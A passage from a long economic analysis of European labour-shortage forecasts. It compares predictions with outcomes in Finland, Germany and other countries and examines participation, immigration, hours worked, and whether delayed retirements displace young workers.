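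The share of Finns aged 20 to 24 who were not in employment, education or training (NEET) rose by four percentage points between 2008 and 2016, to 14.1%. By then, nearly all of the generation whose retirement was expected to cause labour shortages had reached 65.

### Recovery, and the downturn after 2022

Finland's economy began to grow again in 2016. The government wanted 72% of working-age people to be employed by 2019, which IZA World of Labor considered unlikely. That forecast was too pessimistic. By October 2019 the employment rate was 72.0% and unemployment was down to 6.2%, according to official figures reported in The Nomad Today.

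Employers did later have trouble filling jobs, about a decade after the ministry had expected. Statistics Finland counted 91,600 vacancies at the start of March 2022 (*Clearly more open job vacancies in the first quarter of 2022*), and the vacancy rate reached a record 3.9%. Employers described 61% of that year's vacancies as hard to fill, up from under 40% in 2015, according to Statistics Finland's *Job vacancy survey 2022*.

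Vacancies fell year on year in every quarter from mid-2022 until spring 2026, according to Statistics Finland's *Avointen työpaikkojen määrän lasku pysähtyi*. Its *Job vacancy survey 2025* reports that the share employers found hard to fill was down to 33% in 2025. These hiring difficulties should have lasted if retirements had been their main cause, since retired Finns were not returning to work in large numbers.

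Statistics Finland's *Employment grew in the first quarter of 2022 from one year ago* and *Labour force survey 2026, 1st quarter* allow a comparison of the same season before and after the downturn.

| | First quarter 2022 | First quarter 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 2,560,000 | 2,536,000 | −24,000 |
| Unemployed | 194,000 | 306,000 | +112,000 |
| Labour force | 2,754,000 | 2,842,000 | +88,000 |
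| Unemployment rate | 7.0% | 10.8% | +3.8 points |

This downturn differs from the one after 2008 because Finland lost fairly few jobs while its labour force grew by 88,000 people. Arithmetically, that growth accounts for almost four fifths of the rise in unemployment. Forecasters had worried for years that the labour force would shrink.

A growing labour force need not raise unemployment if firms are expanding and hire the extra people, but Finnish firms were not expanding. Petri Malinen, chief economist of the Federation of Finnish Enterprises, said in October 2026 that geopolitical uncertainty was leading companies to postpone recruitment and that cautious consumers gave them little reason to hire. Xinhua's *Finland's unemployment rate climbs to 10.4 pct in September* (2026) reports his remarks, along with a Bank of Finland forecast that unemployment would still be 9.8% in 2027.

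Finland had 2,560,000 people in work in October 2026, 51,000 fewer than a year before, according to Tilastokeskus' *Työllisiä vähemmän lokakuussa 2026 verrattuna vuoden takaiseen* (2026). The unemployment rate, adjusted for seasonal and random variation, was 10.6%. The labour force was 43,000 smaller than in October 2025, although it had still been growing in September. Monthly figures fluctuate, and the margin of error for employment is plus or minus 32,000.

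The youth unemployment rate was 26.1%, and 12.5% of all Finns aged 15 to 24 were unemployed. The number of unemployed people in that age group had already risen by 60%, from 45,100 in 2022 to 72,350 in 2025, according to OECD data in *Infra-Annual Labor Statistics*, from the American database FRED. Over the same three years, the unemployment rate among those aged 25 and over rose from 5.8% to 8.1%, also according to FRED.

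Finland had about two unemployed people for every vacancy in early 2022 and about eleven by September 2026. Tilastokeskus' *Avoimia työpaikkoja vuoden 2026 kolmannella neljänneksellä lähes saman verran kuin vuosi sitten* (2026) counted 26,600 vacancies at the start of that month, when 298,000 people were unemployed. Vacancies fell most over the year in public administration, education, health and social services, although the ministry had expected care work to need more recruits than any other field.

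Finland eventually replaced the people who left the workforce. The ministry's figures imply that fewer than 2.5 million Finns had jobs around 2000. The average for 2025 was 2.59 million, according to Statistics Finland's *Labour force survey 2025*.

### Britain, France and the Netherlands

About fifteen years before Finland's report, Britain had a similar scare over a shortage of young people entering work. In 1988 and 1989, official reports and employers' groups warned of a "demographic time bomb" because the small cohorts born in the 1970s were about to leave school. Banks, shops, hospitals and other employers that relied on school-leavers would have to compete for them or recruit older women instead.

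The number of school-leavers did fall, and by more than the birth figures implied, because more teenagers stayed in education. But a recession began in 1990, and by early 1993 nearly three million people in Britain were unemployed. Young people were worse affected than other adults, even though fewer of them were entering the labour market than before.

In the early 2000s, many French politicians and commentators expected retirements to bring down the country's persistently high unemployment, because the first post-war cohorts would start turning 60, then the normal pension age, in 2006. This seemed to be happening at first, as unemployment fell to a little over 7% in early 2008. It then rose above 10% and was still around that level in 2015, although large cohorts were reaching their sixties throughout. French governments raised the pension age in the meantime, so fewer people retired than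 the optimists had assumed, but the timing of the rise in unemployment points to the financial crisis and the euro crisis that followed.

The Dutch government asked a commission under Peter Bakker, then head of the postal company TNT, how to get more people into work. In June 2008 the commission warned that the Netherlands would be several hundred thousand workers short by the mid-2010s. In 2015 the country had more than 600,000 unemployed. The commission could not have known that the investment bank Lehman Brothers would collapse three months after its report.

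The warning may also have helped to prevent the Dutch shortage. The Dutch chapter of *Effects of population changes in the labour market* (Räisänen and Maunu, 2019) estimates that policy measures added almost 700,000 people to the labour force. If that is right, the government did much of what the commission wanted. But extra workers cannot explain why hundreds of thousands of people had no job in 2015. Employers' demand for workers must have been weaker than the commission expected.

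### When Europe would run out of workers

In *Arbetskraftsprognos 2002* (2002), Sweden's statistical office, SCB, calculated that the country would have 45,000 fewer people in work by 2020 if participation and unemployment stayed at their 2000 levels. It would have 130,000 more if more middle-aged people joined the labour force and unemployment was 4%. Employment grew by several hundred thousand, far more than in either scenario, and immigrants filled many of the jobs.

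The European Commission made a similar error for the whole EU. In 2006 it projected that employment in the then 25 member states would grow until about 2017 and then decline as the working-age population shrank. Employment was weaker than projected in the first decade because it fell after 2008 and recovered slowly. After 2017 it kept growing instead of declining, apart from a dip in the pandemic year of 2020.

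By the late 2010s, the evidence seemed increasingly to support the forecasts. Räisänen and Maunu compared Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden, Latvia, Estonia and Finland, and found that employment rates had risen and unemployment had fallen in all six. They saw this as a typical effect of a shrinking working-age population. But all six countries were also recovering economically, which would have had the same effect on its own.

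In the same year, Stehrer and Leitner (2019) estimated in *Demographic Challenges for Labour Supply and Growth* when each EU country would run short of workers. They work at wiiw, an economic research institute in Vienna. Like Prognos, they calculated supply from population and participation, and demand from output and output per worker. They used Eurostat's population projections and assumed that participation among people aged 15 to 64 would rise towards 75%, or by another 2.5 percentage points in countries already above that. They also assumed that output and productivity would continue to grow at their past trends. Starting from the number of workers in 2017, they calculated the year in which demand would overtake supply.

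The time it takes labour demand to catch up with supply depends on the initial unemployment rate and how quickly the gap closes. If unemployment starts at 6%, demand grows by 0.5% a year and supply shrinks by 0.5% a year, it takes about six years. If demand grows by only 0.25% a year, it takes eight years. If demand shrinks as fast as supply, the gap never closes.

Supply here includes the unemployed, so in the threshold year everyone in the labour force would have a job. In practice, employers would struggle to hire long before that.

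| | Threshold year in the main scenario | If participation rises towards 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic | 2021 | 2029 |
| Bulgaria | 2022 | 2028 |
| Germany | 2024 | 2027 |
| Hungary | 2024 | 2037 |
| EU as a whole | 2029 | 2042 |
| Finland | 2043 | after 2050 |

Poland and the Czech Republic were forecast to run out of workers in 2021, while Denmark and France would not do so before 2050. Finland's late date is due in large part to immigration. Stehrer and Leitner forecast that without any immigration, Finland would run short in 2030.

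The last column shows how much the dates depend on the participation rate. A rate of 85% is ambitious but possible, since Sweden's was already more than 80%. Reaching it would delay the shortage by 13 years in Hungary and in the EU as a whole, but by only three years in Germany.

The forecast has so far been most clearly wrong for Germany, which was supposed to run out of workers in 2024 but had 2.9 million registered unemployed in late 2025. Vacancies there fell below one million in the third quarter of 2026 (IAB, 2026). The Czech Republic and Poland came closest to the forecast. Unemployment in both was around 3% in the early 2020s, among the lowest rates in Europe, and employers brought in many workers from Ukraine.

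The treatment of recessions probably explains much of the error. Stehrer and Leitner left out 2008, 2009, 2010 and 2012 when they calculated trend growth for 2003 to 2017. This is a reasonable way to estimate growth in normal times, but a forecast for ten or twenty years that includes no recessions will overstate demand for workers. Recessions kept the shortages forecast earlier for Finland, Britain and the Netherlands from appearing on time.

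### Those who doubted the shortage

Trade unions were among the early sceptics. In 2005, the British Trades Union Congress argued that Britain could keep its pension age at 65 if 80% of working-age people had jobs, which was the government's own target. AK Europa (2023), from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this proposal and a similar argument made in 2011 by the European trade unions' research institute. In another AK Europa text, the Austrian economists Wöss and Türk argued that the debate had focused almost exclusively on people's ages. In their view, paying for pensions depends on how many people work compared with how many draw a pension or unemployment benefit.

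Jo Michell, an economist at the University of the West of England, compared two dependency ratios in the FEPS brief of 2016. The usual ratio divides the number of people under 15 or over 64 by the number of working age. The economic dependency ratio divides the number of people without a job, whatever their age, by the number who have one. Britain, Italy and Greece all had a usual ratio of about 0.55, but their economic ratios were 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 respectively.

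In a population of 1,000 with an ordinary ratio of 0.55, about 645 people are of working age. At an economic ratio of 1.0, as in Britain, 500 people have jobs. At the Greek ratio of 2.0, only 333 do. If the British population ages until its ordinary ratio is 0.65, and the same share of working-age people have jobs, the economic ratio rises from 1.0 to about 1.13. That increase is a real burden, but it is much smaller than the difference between Britain and Greece, which has nothing to do with age.

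Michell also pointed out that the economic ratio had continued to fall in Germany and Britain while their populations aged, because more people of working age had found jobs. He concluded that governments with high unemployment would gain more by reducing it than by making people with jobs work for longer.

The sceptical unions had an interest in stopping the pension age from rising, just as the employers' associations that warned of shortages had an interest in having more workers to choose from. The sceptics' argument shows that a country can support its pensioners if enough people work. It doesn't address the employers' question of whether the people available could fill particular vacancies, for example whether an unemployed Greek graduate could replace a retired electrician in Bavaria.

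The sceptics have a good record on the main point, though. In Finland, Britain, France and the Netherlands, unemployment turned out to be the larger problem in the years for which others had forecast a labour shortage or said that jobs would be easier to find. The sceptics had less success persuading governments. Finland's labour supply held up after 2008 mainly because older people worked longer, while employment among the young fell, nearly the opposite of what Michell recommended.

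### Forecasts and outcomes

The verdicts below separate predictions about the number of people from predictions about jobs.

| Forecast | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1988–89: far fewer school-leavers | Their number fell, and more of them stayed in education | Hit |
| Britain, 1988–89: employers will have to compete for the young | Nearly three million unemployed by early 1993 | Miss |
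| France, early 2000s: retirements will cut unemployment | It fell until 2008, then rose above 10% | Miss after a promising start |
| Sweden, 2002: between 45,000 fewer and 130,000 more people in work by 2020 | Several hundred thousand more | Miss |
| Finland, 2003: the working-age population will start to shrink around 2010 | It was shrinking by the mid-2010s | Hit |
| Finland, 2003: 15,000 too few workers each year in the early 2010s | Record low vacancy rate in late 2013; hiring difficulties peaked in 2022 | Miss |
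| Finland, 2003: no shortage if the economy is weak | The economy stagnated and no general shortage appeared | Hit |
| European Commission, 2006: EU employment will peak around 2017 | It continued to grow | Miss |
| Netherlands, 2008: several hundred thousand workers short by 2015 | More than 600,000 unemployed in 2015 | Miss |
| FEPS, 2016: unemployment matters more than ageing in many countries | True of Finland in 2026; less so during the hiring difficulties of 2022 | Mostly a hit |
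| wiiw, 2019: Poland and the Czech Republic run out of workers in 2021 | Unemployment of around 3% | Near miss |
| wiiw, 2019: Germany runs out of workers in 2024 | 2.9 million registered unemployed in late 2025 | Miss |
| wiiw, 2019: the EU as a whole runs out of workers in 2029 | | Still open |

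## Later retirement, more women at work and immigration

Recessions delayed the predicted shortages by reducing demand for workers, but supply was also larger than forecast. The euro area's labour force grew by 7.8 million people, to 173 million, between the end of 2019 and 2025 (Consolo, Dias Da Silva and colleagues, *Drivers of the labour force in the euro area*, 2026), even though large cohorts were retiring throughout those years.

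### Population and participation

A labour force can change because the population of working age grows or shrinks, because its mix of ages shifts, or because people of a given age become more likely to work:

change in labour force = effect of population size + effect of age structure + effect of participation within age groups

Migration affects the first two terms, since immigrants add to the population and are younger on average. Forecasters often list it separately.

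In the euro area, the population aged 15 to 74 grew by 5.8 million from late 2019 to late 2025, mostly through immigration. At the old participation rate of 64.6%, that adds 3.7 million workers. The rate also rose to 66.2%, which adds another 4.2 million (1.6% of about 261 million people). The total of 7.9 million matches the published figure apart from rounding.

The second effect already includes the fall in participation caused by ageing, so participation within age groups must have risen by more than 1.6 points. Over the longer period from 2009 to 2024, the euro area's participation rate also rose, by 3.1 points, even though the shift towards older age groups pushed it down. The US rate fell by 2 points.

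A 2015 projection for Germany shows which part forecasters got wrong. In *Demographischer Wandel und Fachkräfteentwicklung*, Fuchs and Weber projected that the country's labour force potential would fall from 45.7 million in 2014 to 42.2 million in 2030, with net immigration of 200,000 people a year. Labour force potential is the labour force plus people who would work if circumstances were better. The table compares the yearly average of their projection with the forecast for 2026 by IAB (2026), the institute where Fuchs and Weber worked.

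| Effect on Germany's labour force potential | Projected in 2015, average per year to 2030 | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ageing and small cohorts | −510,000 | −470,000 |
| Participation | +80,000 | +260,000 |
| Migration | +210,000 | +170,000 |
| Total | −220,000 | −40,000 |

The demographic loss is close to the projection. Participation is adding about three times as much as projected, and in several years immigration was far higher than assumed. The potential labour force was still 48.6 million in 2026, so it would have to fall by more than six million in four years for the projection to come true. Revisions to the statistics account for part of this difference, but not most of it.

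In 2017, the Bundesbank's *Demographic change could weaken economic growth* also predicted a decline too early, forecasting that Germany's labour force potential would peak in 2021 and then fall significantly. The labour force potential instead grew by another 1.1 million people between 2021 and 2025.

Employers could also hire unemployed people. The German chapter in Räisänen and Maunu estimates that the share of the labour force potential with a job rose by nine percentage points in 14 years, to 94% in 2018. Nine per cent of 47.5 million is more than four million people. A forecast based only on the size of the labour force would have missed most of them. In the euro area, the unemployed filled 63% of jobs between 2015 and 2019, according to research by European Central Bank economists reported in Cyprus Mail's *Euro area wage growth to slow despite record low unemployment* (2026). The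 unemployed have since become a less important source of workers.

### Working into the sixties

The EU had nearly 40 million employees aged 55 or over in 2023, up from 23.8 million in 2010, according to *Keeping older workers in the labour force*, a 2025 report from Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions. Some of the increase came from baby boomers reaching that age, but their employment rate also rose by almost 20 percentage points, to about 64% in 2023 among those aged 55 to 64. If the rate had not risen, the EU would have had roughly 27 or 28 million older employees, so about three quarters of the increase came from people working longer.

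Employment among older people in the euro area has risen mostly because fewer are retiring, and few retired people are returning to work, Furbach and Moura (2026) find in *What drives employment trends among older workers?*. People aged 55 to 74 made up only 34% of the working-age population in 2022, but they contributed 1.4 percentage points to the 1.7-point rise in the employment rate from 2022 to the end of 2025. People aged 25 to 54 contributed 0.7 points and those under 25 contributed nothing, while population ageing lowered the rate by 0.4 points.

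Furbach and Moura found only a weak link between higher statutory pension ages and later retirement. The age at which people leave work rose by about half a year on average from 2022 to 2024, and it did not rise much more in countries that had raised the statutory age. The link was stronger between 2000 and 2019, but still only partial.

Their test probably understates the effect of pension reform, because governments can close early exits without changing the standard pension age. Germany ended a publicly subsidised early retirement scheme in 2009. In Finland, people who lost their jobs late in their careers could draw earnings-related benefits until they retired, an arrangement known as the "unemployment tunnel". Governments raised the qualifying age in steps, and fewer people in the affected age groups became unemployed, according to the Finnish chapter in Räisänen and Maunu. This is better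 evidence of cause and effect than a national trend, because each change applied only to certain ages.

Finland has also raised its earliest pension age from 63 to 65 for people born between 1962 and 1964, and will link it to life expectancy for those born later. Such reforms increase the labour supply, whatever their effect on job openings for young people.

Education, health and lighter work account for much of the rest. People with more education are more likely to work at every age, and each cohort reaching 60 is better educated than the last. Among Finnish women close to 60, participation rose from about 60% in the late 1990s to 84% in 2016, according to the Bank of Finland Bulletin's *The influence of age, gender and education on labour supply in Finland*.

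Eurofound also credits tight labour markets, in which employers try harder to keep their staff. The share of older workers who stayed with the same employer rose from 44% in 2010 to 57% in 2022. But a shortage of workers can't be the main cause. Furbach and Moura show that the share of people who are retired fell steadily from 2006 to 2024 and hardly responded to the business cycle. If employers had been keeping older people mainly because they couldn't find younger ones, the trend should have stalled during the long slump after 2008.

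### Women and part-time work

Women's labour force participation has risen most at older ages. Among women aged 55 to 64 in the euro area, it rose by more than 20 percentage points between 2009 and 2024, so later retirement and the growth in women's employment largely overlap. Younger women also gained from subsidised childcare, better parental leave and tax changes. At the end of 2025, women's participation rate was still 9 points below men's.

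In Germany more than 90% of women with German citizenship aged 40 to 49 were already in the labour force by the late 2010s, so few more can join it. There is more scope to increase hours, since about half of employed women there work part-time. The Bundesbank's *The impact of demographic change on labour supply and growth in Germany*, published in 2026, reports that many women would like to work longer hours. Childcare is often inadequate, and the tax and benefit rules mean married second earners gain little from extra work.

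Germany had 16.9 million part-time employees in 2025, men and women, who worked an average of 18.7 hours a week. If each of them worked one more hour a week, the extra work would equal that of about 555,000 average employees and make up for slightly more than one year of the demographic loss. They would have to add another weekly hour each year to keep making up for the loss while the retirement wave lasts.

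Part-timers' average week was 17.6 hours in 2019 and has lengthened by 1.1 hours in six years. The 2019 vbw study assumed about the same rate of increase in its list of measures to close the gap.

### Immigration and the assumptions about it

Immigration was the least predictable part of every projection. Finland's Ministry of Labour assumed in 2003 that 5,000 more people a year would move to the country than leave it. Net immigration was about 15,000 a year by the late 2010s and nearly 58,000 in 2023. The extra 10,000 people a year in the late 2010s equalled two-thirds of the yearly shortfall of 15,000 workers that the ministry had forecast, though not all of them were of working age or found jobs.

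The Prognos forecast for Germany assumed net immigration of 200,000 a year from 2021, or a million people over five years. The actual net total was about 3.1 million, nearly half of it in 2022, when millions of Ukrainians fled Russia's invasion.

The assumption was low even without that war, which nobody could have forecast. Net immigration had averaged 300,000 a year between 1991 and 2018. In the German chapter in Räisänen and Maunu, Klinger and Fuchs still considered 200,000 reasonable, because special circumstances such as the euro crisis and the arrival of refugees in 2015 and 2016 had raised the average. They warned that assuming 400,000 would treat exceptional years as the norm. Each of those events was exceptional, but such events had happened often enough that a forecast that assumed none was likely to be too low.

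The effect on employment was large. IAB-Forum's *Employment growth in Germany from 2017 to 2024* (2026) splits the change in the number of workers aged 15 to 64 in the same way as the formula above:

| Effect | Change in employment, 2017–2024 |
|---|---|
| Larger working-age population | +620,000 |
| Shift towards groups less likely to work | −140,000 |
| Higher employment rates within groups | +450,000 |
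| Total | about +930,000 |

The first row is the net result of two much larger changes. Employment rose by nearly 2.9 million among people with a migration background and fell by about 1.9 million among everyone else. The number of people without a migration background fell mainly because they were ageing, and anyone who turned 65 dropped out of these figures even if they kept working. The fall therefore does not mean that immigrants pushed others out of their jobs.

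In the euro area, foreign workers made up about 8% of the labour force in 2021 but accounted for more than half of its growth over the next four years. They went disproportionately into industries with many vacancies, such as construction, hospitality and information technology, and their unemployment rate fell from 12% to 10.5%. Consolo and colleagues conclude that immigration eased shortages without raising overall unemployment. But in 2024, 40% of graduates from outside the EU worked in jobs that did not require a degree, nearly twice the share among nationals.

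### More workers, but shorter hours

All these figures count the number of people working rather than the hours they work. This is a serious objection to the claim that labour supply held up, because many of the additional workers are women and older people, who tend to work shorter hours. The Bundesbank estimates that working Germans aged 65 to 74 work about half as many hours as those aged 35 to 54.

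Average hours per worker can fall while the total amount of work rises. If one person in a household works 40 hours and the other takes a job of 20 hours, the average drops from 40 to 30 while the total rises from 40 to 60. Many of Germany's part-timers would not have worked at all in the past. Total hours are therefore the better measure of how much work is done, and in Germany they rose by roughly a tenth between 2005 and 2019. IAB's figures show a different trend since then.

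| Germany | 2019 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in work | 45.3 million | 46.0 million | +1.5% |
| Hours per person per year | 1,372 | 1,332 | −2.9% |
| Total hours | 62.1 billion | 61.3 billion | −1.4% |

So for the years since 2019 the objection is right about Germany. Employment reached a record while the amount of work done fell slightly.

Between 2019 and 2025, hours fell mainly because employees recorded about 22 more hours of sick leave a year and worked about 12 fewer hours of overtime. The country also lost 480,000 self-employed people, who work much longer hours than employees. IAB attributes the jump in recorded sickness mainly to electronic sick notes, introduced in 2022, which capture short illnesses that people used not to report. Part of the decline in hours may therefore reflect better recording rather than less work. Part-time work spread, but the average agreed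 working week of all employees barely changed, from 30.2 to 30.4 hours, because part-timers worked longer hours than before.

Adjusting for shorter hours also reduces the error in the Prognos forecast, which held weekly hours constant and predicted 42 million available workers in 2025. The work that 46 million people did that year would have taken 44.6 million at 2019's average hours. By that measure, the forecast was still too low by about 2.6 million workers, rather than four million.

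In the euro area as a whole, average hours worked are only slightly below their 2019 level, while the labour force has grown by almost 5% and unemployment has fallen. Total hours worked must therefore have increased.

### How much further participation and immigration can rise

If people in their sixties in the euro area were as likely to work as those in Japan, the euro area would have about 12 million more workers. In 2024, 74% of Japanese aged 60 to 64 and 54% of those aged 65 to 69 had a job, compared with 53% and 19% in the euro area. The euro area has roughly 23 million people in the first age group and 21 million in the second. According to Cyprus Mail, the European Commission has projected that the euro area's labour force could shrink by around 11 million by 2035 unless immigration and participation rise.

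The two numbers are similar, but the 12 million overstates the labour available, because more than half of these workers would be 65 or over and many would work part-time. Eurofound found that one in five older employees has a high-risk job, with heavy strain, low mental well-being and financial insecurity. Many others leave work early because of poor health or to look after relatives. A higher pension age does little to keep people in work if they can no longer do their job, unless their employer can offer lighter work. Older people who lose a job also take longer to find another, and some employers discriminate against them.

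Some sources of labour force growth are nearly exhausted. Fewer than 10% of people aged 55 to 59 in the euro area are retired, and that share has stopped falling. About 40% of those aged 60 to 65 are retired, and that share is still falling. In Finland, women born in the 1960s are no more likely to work than those born in the 1950s, after adjusting for age and the business cycle, so the Bank of Finland Bulletin forecast little further gain as younger cohorts replace older ones. Germany's workforce could still grow because the participation rate of women with foreign citizenship was up to 20 percentage points below that of German women. Closing that gap would add several hundred thousand workers.

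Immigration has already slowed. Germany's net immigration was about 250,000 in 2025, too little to offset the 350,000 more deaths than births (IW 2026). The number of hours the German economy can supply began to fall in the same year, according to IWH (2026), an economic research institute in Halle. Shorter working time caused the initial decline, but from 2026 the main cause is the shrinking working-age population. IWH expects the number of hours to fall by about 0.5% a year.

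In IAB's forecast for 2026, net immigration of 230,000 adds 170,000 workers to Germany's labour supply. At that ratio, net immigration of about 285,000 would be enough to prevent the fall in labour supply forecast for that year. If participation stopped rising, Germany would need around 640,000 a year. Since 2000, net immigration has been that high only in 2015, 2022 and 2023.

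## Whether a retirement opens a job for a young worker

Later retirement kept Europe's labour force growing, but it also kept people in posts that others might have filled. Governments once encouraged early retirement for that reason. In 1977 Britain's Labour government described its Job Release Scheme as a way for older workers to retire early and free jobs for the unemployed. In Lille in 1981 the French prime minister, Pierre Mauroy, asked workers to retire at 55 "in order to provide jobs for your sons and daughters". Gruber, Milligan and Wise (2010) collect these and similar statements in *Introduction and Summary*, the opening chapter of a twelve-country study of pensions and youth employment.

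If Mauroy was right, a retirement wave should help young people find work, and a higher pension age should make it harder for them. Both predictions depend on the lump-of-labour assumption, so studies of people who had to retire later than planned also help show whether retirements open jobs for young workers.

### The case against a fixed number of jobs

The lump-of-labour assumption, taken literally, means that each additional older worker displaces one younger worker. The standard objection is that the number of jobs depends on how much people spend and what it costs to employ someone, and retirement changes both.

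A woman who earns €2,500 a month after tax and retires on a pension of €1,600 has €900 a month less to spend. She still buys food, holidays and medical care, but people who are still working pay for most of her pension through contributions and taxes. Her retirement frees one post and slightly reduces the demand for other people's work. Her employer may also shrink or grow as a result. For example, a firm may turn down orders after its only experienced toolmaker retires, when it might have been able to take on an apprentice if he had stayed.

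If more older people stay in work, wages should also grow more slowly until employers want to hire everyone available. Boeri, Garibaldi and Moen (*In medio stat victus*, 2021) accept this for labour markets where pay moves freely. But where collective agreements fix pay and the law makes dismissal difficult, a firm may have to keep paying someone it expected to retire, and it can save money only by employing fewer other people. They expect this mainly in the short run and in recessions. The lump-of-labour assumption can therefore be roughly right for a firm over two years even if it is wrong for a country over twenty.

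### Old and young across twelve countries

Men's employment fell less in the countries where women's employment rose most, the opposite of what would be expected if the number of jobs were fixed. Between 1983 and the early 2000s, the women's employment rate rose by 23 percentage points on average in the six countries with the largest increases, and the men's rate fell by 2 points. In the other six countries, the women's rate rose by 6 points and the men's fell by 4.

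Gruber and colleagues compare employment among people aged 55 to 64 and those aged 20 to 24. Germany made early retirement much more attractive in 1972. Over the next four years, the older group's employment rate fell by 7 percentage points, but youth employment also fell, by 2 points, and youth unemployment rose by 1.7 points. After Denmark introduced an early retirement benefit in 1979, employment among men aged 61 to 65 fell by almost 23 points in five years. Youth employment fell and youth unemployment rose, each by about 4 points.

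Once older people's employment later began to recover in each country, their employment rate rose by 8.1 percentage points on average and young people's by 4.7, after adjustment for economic growth and the size of manufacturing. In regressions with similar adjustments, each additional percentage point in older people's employment rate goes with a rate 0.5 to 0.9 points higher among the young.

The main weakness of this evidence is that employment at all ages rises in booms and falls in recessions. Suppose that a boom raises the employment rates of older and younger people by 3 percentage points, but each additional point among older people lowers the youth rate by 0.2 points. The youth rate still rises by 2.4 points, so the two groups appear to help each other even though older workers are taking jobs from the young.

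Gruber and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by choosing reforms that governments had not introduced in response to youth unemployment, and by adjusting for growth. But the German comparison spans the recession after the first oil crisis, and the Danish one spans the second. The adjustments may not fully remove the effects of such large shocks. One regression relates youth unemployment to older people's employment three years earlier, which should weaken the influence of the current business cycle. It is the only regression in which higher employment among older people is associated with higher youth unemployment, by 0.11 points for each point. That estimate is borderline statistically significant, and youth employment still rises with older people's employment in this regression.

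They also found that youth unemployment was slightly higher in countries whose pension rules most heavily penalised working longer. Employment protection could explain this even if older workers' retirement has no effect on young people's jobs. Boeri and colleagues show that people retire earlier in countries with strict protection against dismissal, where early retirement gives firms a way to shed staff. Strict protection may also make employers reluctant to hire beginners.

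Since 2008, employment among young and older people has often moved in opposite directions. Between 2007 and 2013, the number of people aged 15 to 24 in work in the euro area fell by almost 17%, while the employment rate of those aged 55 to 65 rose by about 10 percentage points. Finland's figures for 2008 to 2015 showed the same pattern. These figures don't establish whether one change caused the other. The older evidence makes it very unlikely that, over several decades, each older person who stayed in work took a job from a young one, because a loss that large should have been visible in at least some of the twelve countries. It doesn't rule out a smaller or temporary loss.

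### Firms that had to keep older workers

Pension reforms allow a better test, because they make it possible to compare similar firms in the same industry. One firm may have three employees who were about to retire and suddenly cannot, while another has none. If the first firm then hires fewer people than the second, the business cycle is an unlikely explanation, since both firms face the same one.

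Italy provided such a test in December 2011, when a government less than three weeks old tightened the pension rules during a debt crisis. The changes took effect in January, and some people had to work up to six years longer. Boeri and colleagues describe the record of one woman, born in 1951, who had planned to retire in November 2012 and had to wait until August 2018.

The study used social security records for about 80,000 private firms with more than 15 employees, of which 27,000 had at least one worker whose retirement the reform delayed. For each such worker, firms employed about 0.7 fewer people aged 30 to 55 in the first year, but only about 0.2 fewer people under 30.

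Carta, D'Amuri and von Wachter (2021), in *Workforce Aging, Pension Reforms, and Firm Outcomes*, studied the same reform and found the opposite. They followed 1,025 firms with at least 50 employees from 2010 to 2014. To isolate the reform's effect on the number of older staff, they used the share of each firm's staff who had unexpectedly lost the right to retire in 2012. A 10% increase in the number of workers aged 55 and over led to 1.8% more workers aged 15 to 34 and 1.3% more aged 35 to 54. That is about one additional young worker for every two additional older ones. Output and labour costs grew in line with employment, so neither changed much per worker, and the higher employment lasted until at least 2014.

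### How one reform can give opposite answers

Boeri and colleagues describe two effects that an additional older worker has on a firm's demand for younger ones:

change in the value of a young worker to the firm = scale effect + complementarity effect

The scale effect is negative, because buildings and machines are fixed in the short run. If a garage has four lifts and four mechanics, a fifth mechanic adds little, so when the oldest stays on, the manager may not renew the youngest one's contract. The complementarity effect is positive when workers of different ages need each other. If the oldest mechanic is the only one who can train apprentices, the garage can take on another apprentice as long as he stays. We can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger, and it can differ from firm to firm.

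In Carta and colleagues' sample, only firms with more than about 170 employees took on more young workers. Larger firms can more easily move people between jobs and expand production. The firms Boeri and colleagues studied averaged about 75 employees, so both results may be right, for firms of different sizes. Boeri and colleagues also estimate that each delayed retirement eliminates more than two jobs in construction but has almost no effect on total employment in manufacturing, mining and utilities.

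Keeping older workers cost the typical affected firm about €100,000 while Italian banks were cutting back on lending. A firm that cannot borrow has to cut spending on other staff immediately. Boeri and colleagues suggest tight credit as a reason for the job losses, but they had no data on firms' finances. A Dutch study by Hut, cited by Carta and colleagues, offers stronger support, finding that delayed retirement reduced the employment of younger workers mainly in firms that were short of cash.

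There is only weak Italian evidence that longer retirement delays displace more people, although they should, because they cost more. The estimated loss is 0.68 jobs when the delay is under two years and 0.73 when it is longer, a difference far smaller than the margin of error.

Older workers compete most directly with people who do the same job. *Labor Substitutability and the Impact of Raising the Retirement Age* (Bovini and Paradisi, 2018) also studied the 2011 reform and, according to Boeri and colleagues, found that the losses were concentrated among people in the same broad group as the older worker, such as manual workers or managers. A 45-year-old is more likely than a 22-year-old to be in the same group as an older colleague, which helps to explain why the middle-aged lost most. Most firms also employ more middle-aged workers than young ones.

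How each study measures the reform may also matter. Carta and colleagues criticise an earlier version of the other study, *Closing the Retirement Door and the Lump of Labor* (Boeri, Garibaldi and Moen, 2017), for measuring delayed retirements as a share of older staff instead of all staff. If a firm of 100 people has two older workers and both have to stay, all of its older staff are affected but only 2% of its workforce, which is a minor problem for the firm.

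The 2021 version uses the number of delayed workers, which creates a different problem. Large firms have more delayed workers than small ones, and they also lose more jobs in a recession, with or without a pension reform. Boeri and colleagues argue that firm size should not distort their result. But they report that the affected firms had been shrinking since before the reform, and that by 2014 the estimated loss had grown to about two jobs for each delayed retirement. One person who stays in a post can hardly displace two others, so part of the estimate probably reflects job losses that would have happened anyway. The estimates of Carta and colleagues are less affected by this problem because they measure everything relative to the firm's workforce, but they provide little evidence about small firms.

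### Fewer hires and slower careers

Most firm-level evidence from outside Italy suggests that firms hire fewer people when older workers stay longer. Germany abolished a special early pension for women born in 1952 or later, which raised the earliest age at which they could draw a pension by at least three years. In *Crowded Career Ladders?*, Badalyan (2026) used records from about 160,000 workplaces for 2012 to 2017 to compare firms that employed the same number of women born from 1950 to 1953 but different numbers affected by the reform. For each older woman who stayed because of the reform, firms hired 0.63 fewer people from outside and promoted 0.46 fewer.

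This result is harder to attribute to a crisis, since German employment was growing in those years. Firms also had years to prepare, because the government passed the reform in 1999, when the first women affected were 47. Yet Badalyan found no significant change in hiring or promotions before these women reached 60.

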